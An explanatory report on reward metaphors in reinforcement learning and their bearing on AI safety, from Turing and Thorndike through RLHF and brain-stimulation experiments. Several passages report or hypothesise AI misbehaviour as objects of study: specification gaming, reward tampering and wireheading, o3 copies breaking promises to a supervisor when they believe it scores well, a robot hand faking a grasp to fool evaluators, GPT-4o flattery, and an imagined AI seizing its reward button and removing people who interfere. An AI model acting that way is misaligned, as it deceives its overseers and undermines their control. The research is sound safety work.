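# How metaphors for reward in reinforcement learning have shaped thinking about AI safety

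## What reward is in reinforcement learning, and four ways of picturing it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers call this number reward. They have used the method to train programs to play board games and robots to walk, and AI companies use it in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

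AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems come to do unintended harm and how to prevent it, have pictured reward as a lesson, as pleasure, as a drug, and as a bare signal for adjusting a program. This report calls each picture, together with the expectations it brings, a framing. The choice of framing matters most for predicting what a trained system will do once it can get the reward without doing the task. A researcher who expects the system to take the reward will spend time guarding the reward mechanism, while one who expects it to carry on with its old habits will look harder at which habits training built.

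### The training loop

Take a cleaning robot with a camera, wheels and a gripper. A trainer stands nearby holding a button. When a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, the trainer presses the button and a training program records a reward of 1. At every other moment the program records 0. (Cleaning robots are a stock example in this field. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used one to illustrate a whole catalogue of possible accidents.)

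The loop starts with a situation, here the camera image. A neural network takes in the image and gives a probability to each possible motor command. The robot picks one command at random according to those probabilities and carries it out, which is the action. The trainer then presses the button or doesn't, which determines the reward. After a batch of attempts, the training program updates the network by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that control how it responds to an image. Then the robot tries again with the updated network.

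The policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. In the robot, it is the network. For a language model, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines it as the model's distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one).

The robot may need ten actions to find a crisp packet and drop it in the bin, and only the tenth comes directly before a press. Training therefore works with the return, the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the attempt (the episode), often with later rewards discounted:

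Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the only press follows the tenth action, the tenth action has a return of 1 and the first has 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the search for the packet also gets credit, but less of it. Language model training often uses a simpler version. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the score only when the response is complete, with 0 for every earlier token, and sets γ to 1, so the return at every token equals the final score.

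The grader is whatever assigns the reward. The robot's grader is a person with a button. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a service the company is phasing out, describes graders that compare an answer with a reference text, run a short Python program, or use a language model with scoring instructions. Customers can combine them. An example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* bases half the score on an exact text match and half on another model's rating of the explanation. All of these graders can make mistakes, much as the trainer can press the button for a dropped glove.

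Most of the updates that matter for this subject come from policy-gradient algorithms, which make sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. These algorithms need an occasional success to reinforce, and OpenAI warns its customers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this kind of training.

### Where the number goes, and whether the policy observes it

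In the loop above, the robot's network receives only images. The reward of 1 goes to the training program, which uses it after the action is over to determine how much to change the network and in which direction. The network works differently on the next attempt because of the reward, but it contains no record of the reward itself.

Descriptions of training often blur whether the model itself receives the reward. OpenAI writes that the model "observes a numeric reward for each" answer, but its next paragraph describes the platform running the grader and applying the update, with no step that shows the model its score. Formal work has a similar convention. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines observed reward as the output of the reward process and the input to the agent, the field's word for a system that acts.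 That definition is fair if the agent includes the learning program, but misleading if the agent means only the policy.

Some systems, though, do have information about reward when they act. The system in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) receives its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs on every step, while a separate procedure uses the same reward to tune the weights. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, put a language model's earlier answers and their scores into its prompt, and later answers improved without any change to the weights. Some designs also train a component to predict return and use its predictions to choose actions, so the system acts on a forecast shaped by past reward. The robot's camera might also record the trainer's thumb pressing the button. The image of the press isn't the reward, but the two occur together reliably enough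 for a network to learn the connection.

Textbooks often say that the agent learns to maximise reward. This is roughly true of the training algorithm, which is designed to change the weights in whatever direction it estimates will raise expected return. If the phrase is meant to describe the trained robot, it says that the robot has reward as its goal and chooses its actions to get it. That claim about the robot's behaviour could be false.

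Suppose the trainer freezes the robot's weights and stops giving it reward. The robot goes on putting rubbish in the bin. Saying that it is still "maximising reward" is a claim about what it would do if putting rubbish in the bin no longer earned reward, and its good record in training can't settle that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, which can keep taking actions that lead to high reward without representing the concept of reward at all. Safety researchers still dispute how much confusion the word "reward" has caused.

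### Four framings of one robot

The button could also sit on a low shelf, within the gripper's reach. The formal theory places the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent can't alter it at will, but nothing guarantees this separation in a physical machine. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. For a language model that writes and runs code, the button might be a grading script in a folder that the model can open.

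Someone who pictures the trainer as a teacher sees each press of the button as a message that the robot is doing the task correctly. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who in 1948 sketched a machine that a teacher would train by reward and punishment. A pupil who has understood the lesson wants the room clean, or whatever else the teacher meant, and has no reason to press the button. If the robot does press it, then on this view the teacher left something unclear.

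If reward is pleasure, the robot enjoys having the button pressed and cleans only as a means to that enjoyment. Once it works out that the button produces the pleasant state, we would expect it to press the button itself, even if it has never tried to. Unlike the teaching framing, this one also raises the moral question of whether the robot experiences enjoyment.

The drug framing sounds similar but depends on different conditions. The essay *Reward button alignment* applies it to a literal button that delivers reward to a hypothetical human-level AI with a brain-like design, which plans ahead and learns to predict reward. The AI needs "a few 'hits'" before it wants more. Telling it about the button isn't enough, just as people become addicted by taking a drug, not by reading about one. The AI also has to see the button being pressed so that the learning process links the reward to the press.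 The essay predicts that the AI will then work hard for whoever controls the button until it can seize the button, after which it will try to remove anyone who might interfere.

Finally, someone can describe the same robot as a program that adjusts weights. The press scales a change to the network, which alone doesn't show what the robot wants. Predicting what the robot will do at the shelf requires knowing what the updates strengthened. If the gripper never touched the button during training, no update directly favoured pressing it, and the robot will probably drive past. It might still press the button, because a neural network generalises and training on one action can shift others. If the gripper knocked the button by accident a few times and the program recorded a 1 each time, pressing has started to become a habit.

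| Framing | What reward is | What the system should want | If the robot can reach the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer teaches | A message about which behaviour is right | The task, as the trainer meant it | It leaves the button alone and keeps cleaning |
| The robot enjoys | A pleasant experience | More of the experience | It presses as soon as it understands what the button does |
| The robot craves | A hit of a drug | The next hit | After enough presses in training, it takes the button, drops the cleaning and guards its supply |
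| A program adjusts weights | A number that scales changes to the policy | Whatever the updates happened to build | It presses if training strengthened pressing or something close to it; otherwise it keeps cleaning |

The pleasure and drug rows are the same for a robot with a long history of visible presses but differ for one that has only read the manual.

### Gaming, tampering and reward-seeking

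The safety literature tends to use "reward hacking" loosely, for every kind of undeserved reward. Amodei and colleagues use the term both for a robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up and for a game-playing program that interferes with the sensor counting its score. The term is useful as a broad category, but the four framings imply different predictions about different cases within it.

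In specification gaming, an agent finds an unintended solution to its task without tampering with the reward mechanism. The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Training rewarded the boat for scoring points, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets that gave points, without finishing the race. The cleaning robot would be gaming its specification if it tipped out the bin and put the same packet back in forty times, with the trainer's button working correctly each time.

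Reward tampering changes the reward mechanism or the information that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two squares in the grid set the reward for each type of object, and the agent switches a setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square. At the start the settings wrongly favour rocks, and visiting the user's square would correct them. An optimal reward-maximiser instead sets both to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds. The derivation shows which behaviour would maximise reward for an ideal agent, but not whether training would produce that behaviour.

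When tampering gives a system direct control of its own reward, researchers call it wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. The robot pressing its own button is wireheading. Amodei and colleagues imagine a less obvious case of tampering, in which a robot earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. This is tampering because the robot's own camera supplies the input to its reward. The robot with the human trainer would gain nothing by closing its eyes, because its reward doesn't depend on what its camera sees.

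The remedies also differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the system cannot gain control of its reward signal. A more careful definition of "rubbish" won't stop the system from pressing the button itself if the button is within reach.

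A system seeks reward when it acts because of its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. Højmark and colleagues tested this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The model could finish a programming task only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then using it. Before the test, the researchers trained the copies further on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. A late copy of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after the second. An earlier copy did so 40% and 24% of the time.

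The documents were fiction, so the broken promises were a response to a belief about reward, whether or not any reward was on offer. Reward-seeking can therefore overlap with the other categories. A reward-seeker may game or tamper if it believes that this will score well. It may also do excellent, honest work as long as its grader and its developers agree, and then its behaviour alone won't show that it is seeking reward. The CoastRunners boat games its task without any notion of a grader, so Højmark and colleagues don't count it as a reward-seeker, though they concede that awareness of one's situation comes in degrees and the boundary isn't sharp.

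A boat going round in circles therefore does little to help us choose between the framings. Its behavior can be explained as a teacher setting a bad exercise, an addict finding a supply, or a program strengthening circling because circling scored. The button on the shelf is a better test, but only if people predict beforehand what the robot will do. If it drives past the button, someone who thinks of reward as pleasure can say afterwards that the robot has come to enjoy cleaning, and someone who thinks of reward as a drug can say that it hadn't yet had enough reward to crave more.

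So the test for each framing is what its adherents predicted before the evidence came in. A forecast counts for more when rival framings predicted something else and when it specified the conditions. *Reward button alignment* does specify them: the button is visible and is pressed a few times. The weight-adjusting framing has to meet the same standard, because "It depends on what training strengthened" fits every possible outcome unless someone uses the training record to predict a particular one.

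## Reward as teaching

Alan Turing described a reward-trained machine, which he called a P-type machine, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory. Its table of instructions starts mostly blank, and a trainer completes it using two signals, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing hoped the machine would lead him to training procedures that resembled the way people teach children.

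### Turing's pleasure and pain machine

Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, reduce Turing's example to five states. Each state has an action, A or B, and a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines which state the machine enters next.

| State | Control symbol | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uncertain | A |
| 2 | 0, definite | B |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B |
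| 4 | Uncertain | A |
| 5 | 1, definite | B |

To find its next state, the machine doubles its present state number, adds 1 if the control symbol is 1, and takes the remainder after dividing by 5. Suppose it starts in state 2. It does B and moves to state 4, where it does A. State 4 has no control symbol, so the machine picks 0 or 1 at random and records it as tentative. If it picks 0, it moves to state 3 and does B again, and the tentative 1 there sends it back to state 2. From then on it repeats the sequence B, A, B.

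If the trainer likes the sequence and sends a pleasure signal, every tentative entry in the table becomes permanent. A pain signal turns all the tentative entries back into blanks, and the machine picks again when it next reaches them. If it had picked 1 in state 4, it would have kept doing A in that state until a pain signal erased the entry.

Neither signal can single out one entry. A trainer who objects only to the choice in state 4 also erases the one in state 3. The trainer knows which choice caused the problem, but the machine can't determine this from the signal.

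Working on paper, Turing used the method to train a machine with an external memory to become a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. But the training demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer, as Copeland and Proudfoot note, and Turing found the result "perhaps a little disappointing" because it wasn't close enough to the way a child learns from a teacher.

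### How much information a reward carries

Two years later, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* gave an argument that may explain part of the trouble. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them given. Turing imagined a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions, getting a blow for every "no" and ending up very sore.

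Information theory makes the limit exact. If a pupil passes a test with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At a 50% success rate each reward carries 1 bit, the most that it can. At 1% it carries about 0.08 bits. A pass at that rate is worth 6.6 bits when it comes, but the other 99 attempts in a hundred produce failures that the pupil could have predicted, worth about 0.01 bits each. Singling out one instruction from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits. A pupil who passes 1% of the time would need about 124 attempts to gather that much, even if it wasted nothing, whereas a teacher who can talk needs one sentence.

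A single reward can change a learner a great deal, since one passing grade may strengthen every step of an answer thousands of words long. But it gives the learner little evidence about which of those steps earned the grade. A sound proof and a lucky guess with the same final answer both receive a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish them.

Turing concluded that rewards and punishments could be only part of teaching, so he proposed adding "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and would then send orders through these channels. He expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

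Language models now have such a channel in their prompts, though developers build it in a different order. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which supervised fine-tuning on example responses teaches a model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning then teaches it which responses are better. Developers can also use the channel to change what a reward seems to mean. In inoculation prompting, for example, they tell the model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is allowed.

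### What people mean when they give a reward

In a more ambitious version of the teaching framing, the learner treats each reward as evidence of what the teacher wants, whereas Turing's machine never interprets its pleasure signal. For example, a two-year-old whose parents give him a sweet for using the toilet might conclude that the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that using it must be right, since his parents don't give him sweets without a reason.

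*Social is special* (2017), by Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, pointed out that psychologists have often assumed feedback from people works in the first way, through ordinary reward learning. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, tested which of the two lessons people have in mind when they teach. It began by defining two learners.

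The first adds up feedback. It values an action by the feedback f that it gets now plus the most that it can expect later, with a discount γ:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

The second learner uses feedback to infer π\*, the policy that the teacher is trying to teach:

P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

A learner that treats reward as evidence of what its teacher wants starts with a prior belief about what that might be. For each possibility, it multiplies its prior by the probability that a teacher who wanted that would have responded to each action as this teacher did. It then takes the action most likely to be correct. A hundredth reward for the same action only confirms what the learner already believed, so it has no reason to seek another.

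The two learners behave alike when a lesson involves a single action, such as pressing a lever, but differently when it has several steps. Ho and colleagues used a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach a house at the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, staying out of the other four squares, which are garden.

Suppose the owner praises every correct step, worth 0.5, and scolds every wrong one, worth −0.5. The direct route is up, up, right, right. It earns four praises, or 2.0 in total, and ends the day's training. But the dog could instead go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden, and left to the square where it started. It would get three praises on the path, two scoldings in the garden and another praise for leaving it, for a net gain of 1.0, and it could then repeat the loop.

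A learner that maximises the sum of feedback takes the loop. It does so even if it discounts later feedback by a factor of 0.9 per step, because endless circling is then worth about 2.04 and walking straight home about 1.72. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and the CoastRunners boat was in one too. The learner that infers a target uses the same feedback to learn which steps were right, and goes into the house.

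So if people expect learners to maximise reward, they should avoid creating loops like this, but most didn't. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online gave feedback on 24 single steps, each taken by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback along the six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the total was positive for 36 of the 39. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so most had not assumed that the scoldings would put the dog off.

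Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a reward-maximising dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Ho and colleagues counted only one person in the whole experiment whose feedback suited a reward-maximiser.

Judging isolated steps by 24 dogs is an odd way to teach, so the next experiments gave each person one dog, which improved from day to day according to a script. Among 37 people who trained it for eight days, feedback for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average, and 24 of them gave it a positive total. Among another 41 people who first watched seven days of perfect performance, the average fell to +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People do reduce rewards as a learner succeeds, but slowly,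 and praise for the correct steps never disappeared.

In the most telling experiment, Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to teach six learning programs that responded to their feedback. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two inferred what the teacher was trying to teach. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two inferring programs learned the whole task. The reward maximisers kept collecting praise on the path instead of entering the house. The inferring programs also did better in two repeats with 180 people each, one without random exploration and one with a virtual child in place of the dog.

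People kept using the method even though they could watch it fail. They didn't cut the rewards that the maximisers were exploiting, and in the first of these experiments they gave slightly more praise for the steps on the way to the programs that planned ahead and so exploited the loops best. Yet in simulations, all six programs, including the maximisers, learned the task from a scripted teacher that gave a large reward only for reaching the house and punished detours.

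That scripted strategy has a drawback that goes back to Turing's limit. Until the learner first finds the house, it gets no positive feedback and little information about the route. Praise along the way is informative, but it can create a loop. Parents and dog owners seem to favour such praise, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly make the same mistake.

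These results concern teachers, since no real dog took part and the programs interpreted feedback only because their designers had made them do so. Separate evidence suggests that people also look for a message in the punishment they receive. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing. A person who rewards a machine will probably assume that it understands feedback in a similar way, whether or not it does.

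### Treating the reward function as evidence

Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind, and a system that follows it in situations they never considered can do harm. As one response, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose designing the system to treat reward functions as "merely observations about what the designer actually wants", made in the context of the training environment.

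Call the written reward r̃, the training environment M, and a candidate for the designer's true aim r. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | r̃, M) ∝ P(r) × exp(β Vᵣ(r̃)) / Σ exp(β Vᵣ(r′))

Here Vᵣ(r̃) is the score under r of the behaviour that the written reward produces in M. The sum in the denominator runs over every reward r′ that the designer could have written. The number β represents the designer's skill. The higher it is, the more confidently the system can assume that she chose a reward that served her aim.

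Return to the cleaning robot, but suppose its designer has now written a reward of 1 for every object that it puts in the bin. The office she had in mind has two crisp packets on the floor and no documents. The only other reward she considered was one for standing still. Before seeing her choice, the robot gives equal probability to each of three aims:

- She wants every object binned, at a value of 1 each.
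- She wants rubbish binned, at a value of 1 each, but binning a document costs 10.
- She wants objects left where they are, and binning any of them costs 1.

Under either of the first two aims, the written reward produces behaviour worth 2 in the training office, while standing still is worth 0. With β set to 1, the probability that she would write this reward is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Under the third aim, the behaviour is worth −2, so the probability is 0.12. Dividing each aim's probability by the sum of all three gives 47% for each of the first two aims and 6% for the third.

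Now the robot finds a contract on the floor. The written reward, read literally, gives 1 for binning it. The robot's expected value for binning it is about −4.3, because the designer's choice provided no evidence on whether she cares about documents. The office she had in mind contained no documents, so both leading aims predicted the same choice. For a crisp packet the expected value is about +0.9, so the robot bins it.

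Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further and had their systems avoid risk where the plausible aims disagree. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including choosing the plan with the best worst case. The list of candidate aims limits how useful such a cautious robot can be. Applied strictly to this example, the rule would also keep the robot from binning crisp packets, because there is a 6% chance that the designer wants them left alone.

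The method also needs more background information than a training program normally has. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the system has the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen, and a way to predict how a planner would behave under each one. The method also needs a sensible prior over true aims. If that prior leaves out the possibility that documents matter, the system cannot infer it.

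### Assistance games

A designer may not want to write a reward function at all. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The payoff depends on the state s, on what the human and the robot each do, and on θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, though both know the initial probability of each of its values. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without any extra reward for either.

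Suppose a trainer wants the robot to clear away cups as well as crisp packets. A packet lies by her foot and a cup stands across the room. She might pick up the packet first if she only wanted a tidy room, but if the robot is watching, it makes more sense for her to fetch the cup. Anyone would pick up the packet, and only fetching the cup shows that she wants cups cleared away too. A robot that expects to be taught can learn more from that choice than one that assumes she is just tidying up.

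Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of behaviour when they solved larger versions of the game than earlier methods could handle. In their solutions, the human players taught, the robots interpreted the humans' actions as teaching, and the humans got more of what they wanted. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that the two strategies are hard to separate because the human's best action depends on both her aim and what the robot currently believes about it.

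This version of the framing predicts that the robot will leave the button on the low shelf alone. The robot's payoff depends on θ, which pressing the button doesn't change. The robot also learns nothing from its own press, since only a press by the trainer is evidence about what the trainer wants. But this prediction applies to a system built to play an assistance game, with a good model of the person it is helping. It doesn't carry over to a robot trained on button presses with a policy-gradient algorithm.

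Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that the usual assumption of fixed preferences does not hold in conversation, because users also revise their goals. Their method keeps a changing list of candidate goals in ordinary language. It uses a language model to simulate users and judge how well each goal fits the conversation. The method matched users' intentions better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly.

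### Learning from human preferences

AI companies adopted a simpler approach. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that it emerged for tasks where writing a reward function is hard, and illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most people can pick the better poem, but hardly anyone could write a formula for what makes it better.

A person compares two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. After thousands of such comparisons, a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score. In the usual version, the difference between the scores determines the predicted choice:

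P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores two points more than response B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. The reward model then grades the language model's responses during reinforcement learning.

This procedure gets around part of Turing's difficulty. A single comparison carries at most one bit of information, but the reward model learns from thousands of them and can then score as many new responses as the training program needs. The procedure also divides the pupil's job in two. The reward model infers what people prefer from their choices, which fits the teaching metaphor. The training program then uses the resulting score as an ordinary reward, and this step does not require the language model to infer what the people meant.

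The approach probably comes only partly from the teaching framing. Lambert traces its reward mathematics to control theory and the word "reward" to research on animal conditioning. He also finds little mention in this literature of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, even though the two problems are closely related.

Like classroom teaching, the approach assumes a teacher with a lesson to give. Lambert doubts that people's preferences are so well defined. They drift, even during a long labelling session, and the way choices are displayed on a screen can affect which one people pick. A reward model reduces many considerations, often from many people, to one number. When those people disagree, a model trained on that number may learn something that none of them would recognise as what they meant to teach.

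### When the pupil learns the teacher

The other risk in teaching is that a pupil learns what pleases the teacher instead of learning the subject. In 1950, Turing wrote that one could regard learning as a search for behaviour "which will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", and that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. Together, these remarks imply that a machine could satisfy its teacher for the wrong reason without the teacher noticing, although Turing didn't draw that conclusion.

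Rewarding a model for an evaluator's approval favors the answer the evaluator believes over the right answer when the two differ. Suppose an evaluator judges answers correctly 95% of the time. A model that always gives the right answer gets approval 95% of the time, because the evaluator wrongly rejects the rest. A model that always gives the answer the evaluator believes gets approval every time. The second model earns more reward because it also gets approval when the evaluator is wrong, and more feedback from the same evaluator won't reverse this.

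The framing therefore predicts flattery where approval depends on agreeing with people, and deception where evaluators judge by appearances that they can't check. Both have happened. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. In one case the robot put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI later said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

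Neither case shows that the system had any concept of a teacher, and the CoastRunners boat had no concept of a grader. We would have reason to prefer the teaching framing to an account based only on updates if a model adapted to whoever was judging it. For example, it might flatter a socialist and a libertarian in opposite directions, or change its behaviour after learning that the grader has different tastes. The o3 copies that acted on invented documents about their grader come closer to this than the robot hand does.

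A learner that interprets its rewards could in principle avoid the problem. If it knew that evaluators tend to approve of flattery, it could treat approval of a flattering answer as weak evidence that the answer was good. But it couldn't learn where the evaluators go wrong from their approval alone. Someone would have to supply answers known to be right, better-informed evaluators, or some other check.

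The teaching framing helped safety researchers when it prompted them to ask what a reward is evidence of. It led to methods that treat a badly written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted, and it gave researchers a reason to expect models to flatter people. Its weakness is that it makes interpretation seem automatic. The people in Ho's experiments kept praising dogs that were walking in circles, apparently because they assumed the dogs would understand the praise as a message. A developer who rewards a model for careful-looking work can similarly assume the model will understand that it should be careful, when it may learn only to appear careful.

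Rewards also have limits as pure messages, even between people and dogs. Ho and colleagues concede that a biscuit probably signals "right", and a shock "wrong", because the dog likes one and dislikes the other. A trainer who swapped them would struggle to teach the dog. The message seems to depend on the reward already being pleasant, and it's far from obvious what, if anything, plays that role when the reward is a number in a training program.

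## Reward as pleasure

People who picture reward as pleasure start from the fact that a dog likes the biscuit it gets as a reward. They treat the reward number in a training program as something the system enjoys, or at least something that works like enjoyment, and they expect the system to seek more of it. The idea is older than computers, and in its first scientific version the animal didn't have to aim at pleasure.

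### A satisfied cat and a hedonistic neuron

The psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called his main rule of learning the law of effect. If an animal responds to a situation and satisfaction follows closely, the connection between situation and response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond that way again. Discomfort weakens the connection. Learning also depends heavily on timing. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if the door of its box opened one second later, but almost certainly never to learn if the door opened 500 seconds later.

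Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour rather than feeling, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Such a state needn't be good for the animal, and he counted overeating and alcohol among the strongest satisfiers for people. He guessed that single nerve cells keep the connections that favour their own life processes and weaken the rest, and he called the learning of an animal "an instinct of its neurones".

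In Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction after a response strengthens a habit, and the animal doesn't have to foresee the satisfaction. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that Thorndike's animals did not learn to expect anything or to associate a situation with the idea of satisfaction, but just came to "feel like" responding in a certain way. A cat, for example, turns a button because turning it worked before.

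In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), A. Harry Klopf, at a US Air Force laboratory, described the single neuron, rather than the whole animal, as a pleasure-seeker. He reasoned that nervous systems resemble societies, so a neuron resembles a man. Citing Aristotle's view that all actions aim at happiness, he took man to be a hedonist and concluded that a neuron is one too, with electrical excitation as its pleasure and inhibition as its pain. Klopf admitted that this argument was less than rigorous, but he drew a definite learning rule from it. If a neuron fires and more excitation reaches it within about a second, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger. If inhibition follows, the inhibitory connections active at the time grow stronger instead.

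The rule makes the same predictions whether or not a neuron's excitation is felt as pleasure. Klopf defined seeking a goal as converging on some state through feedback, which a thermostat also does. He separately claimed that an excited neuron is elementary pleasure, as a felt experience.

This odd theory had a large effect on AI. In the late 1970s Andrew Barto joined a project to assess whether Klopf's idea was worth pursuing, and Richard Sutton, a graduate student, joined later. Barto (2019) recalls that they were surprised to find that AI researchers had mostly neglected learning by trial and error, often because the researchers confused it with correcting errors against known answers. Sutton and Barto went on to write the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which they dedicated to Klopf's memory.

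Sutton and Barto suggest in their textbook that we might think of rewards as analogous to experiences of pleasure and pain, but only in biological systems. In the same passage, they write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward over the long run. A reader who combines the two remarks will picture an agent that, unlike Thorndike's cat, lives for its own pleasure.

### Rats that pressed for current

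Two decades before Klopf's report, an accidental discovery made reward and pleasure seem anatomically linked. Late in 1953 James Olds, at McGill University, was testing a rat with an electrode in its brain. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a later review from the University of Michigan, recounts that the experimenter pressed a button to send current through the electrode whenever the rat approached one corner of its enclosure. Other researchers had just found brain sites where animals avoided stimulation, so he more or less expected the rat to stay away from the corner, but it kept coming back.

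In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner gave each rat a lever that sent a brief current into its brain and produced no food, water or other reward. According to a summary on the study site SimpleStudy, rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed for over 75% of the time with the current on and under 22% with it off. Rats with electrodes in some other brain areas avoided the lever.

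Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported much higher rates. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode far back in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, rats commonly pressed the pedal around 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

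To test whether the pressing was only a compulsion brought on by a small box, Olds had rats run a maze with a pedal at the end. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on day one to about 12 on day four. Other rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a pedal, and endured far more painful shocks to the feet than rats unfed for 24 hours would endure for food. The rats seem to have been pursuing the current, although a rat could also get through a familiar maze by repeating a well-practised series of turns.

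Olds had a theoretical reason for talking about pleasure. The classical theory of the time treated reward as relief, so food rewards a hungry animal by reducing the stimulation that hunger causes. Rats that worked to add stimulation contradicted this theory, and Olds took the result as support for the older, hedonistic view that pleasure pulls behaviour forward while pain pushes it. The Montreal Gazette had announced the discovery of the brain's pleasure area in 1954, and *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (Olds, 1956) brought similar language to the readers of Scientific American. A few human patients with electrodes in similar places reported extreme euphoria.

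Rats can't report what they feel, and a high rate of lever pressing shows only that something keeps them pressing. A textbook from Macmillan Learning explains that scientists now speak of "reward centers" rather than pleasure centers because only the rats know what they experience.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a way to distinguish between the possibilities. Rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Experimenters can use these reactions to measure enjoyment without making the animal work for anything. Many scientists had thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger, was the brain's pleasure signal. In experiments published from 1989 onwards, Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in rats' reward systems. The rats stopped eating and would have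 starved without tube feeding, but they still reacted to sugar on their tongues as if they liked it as much as ever.

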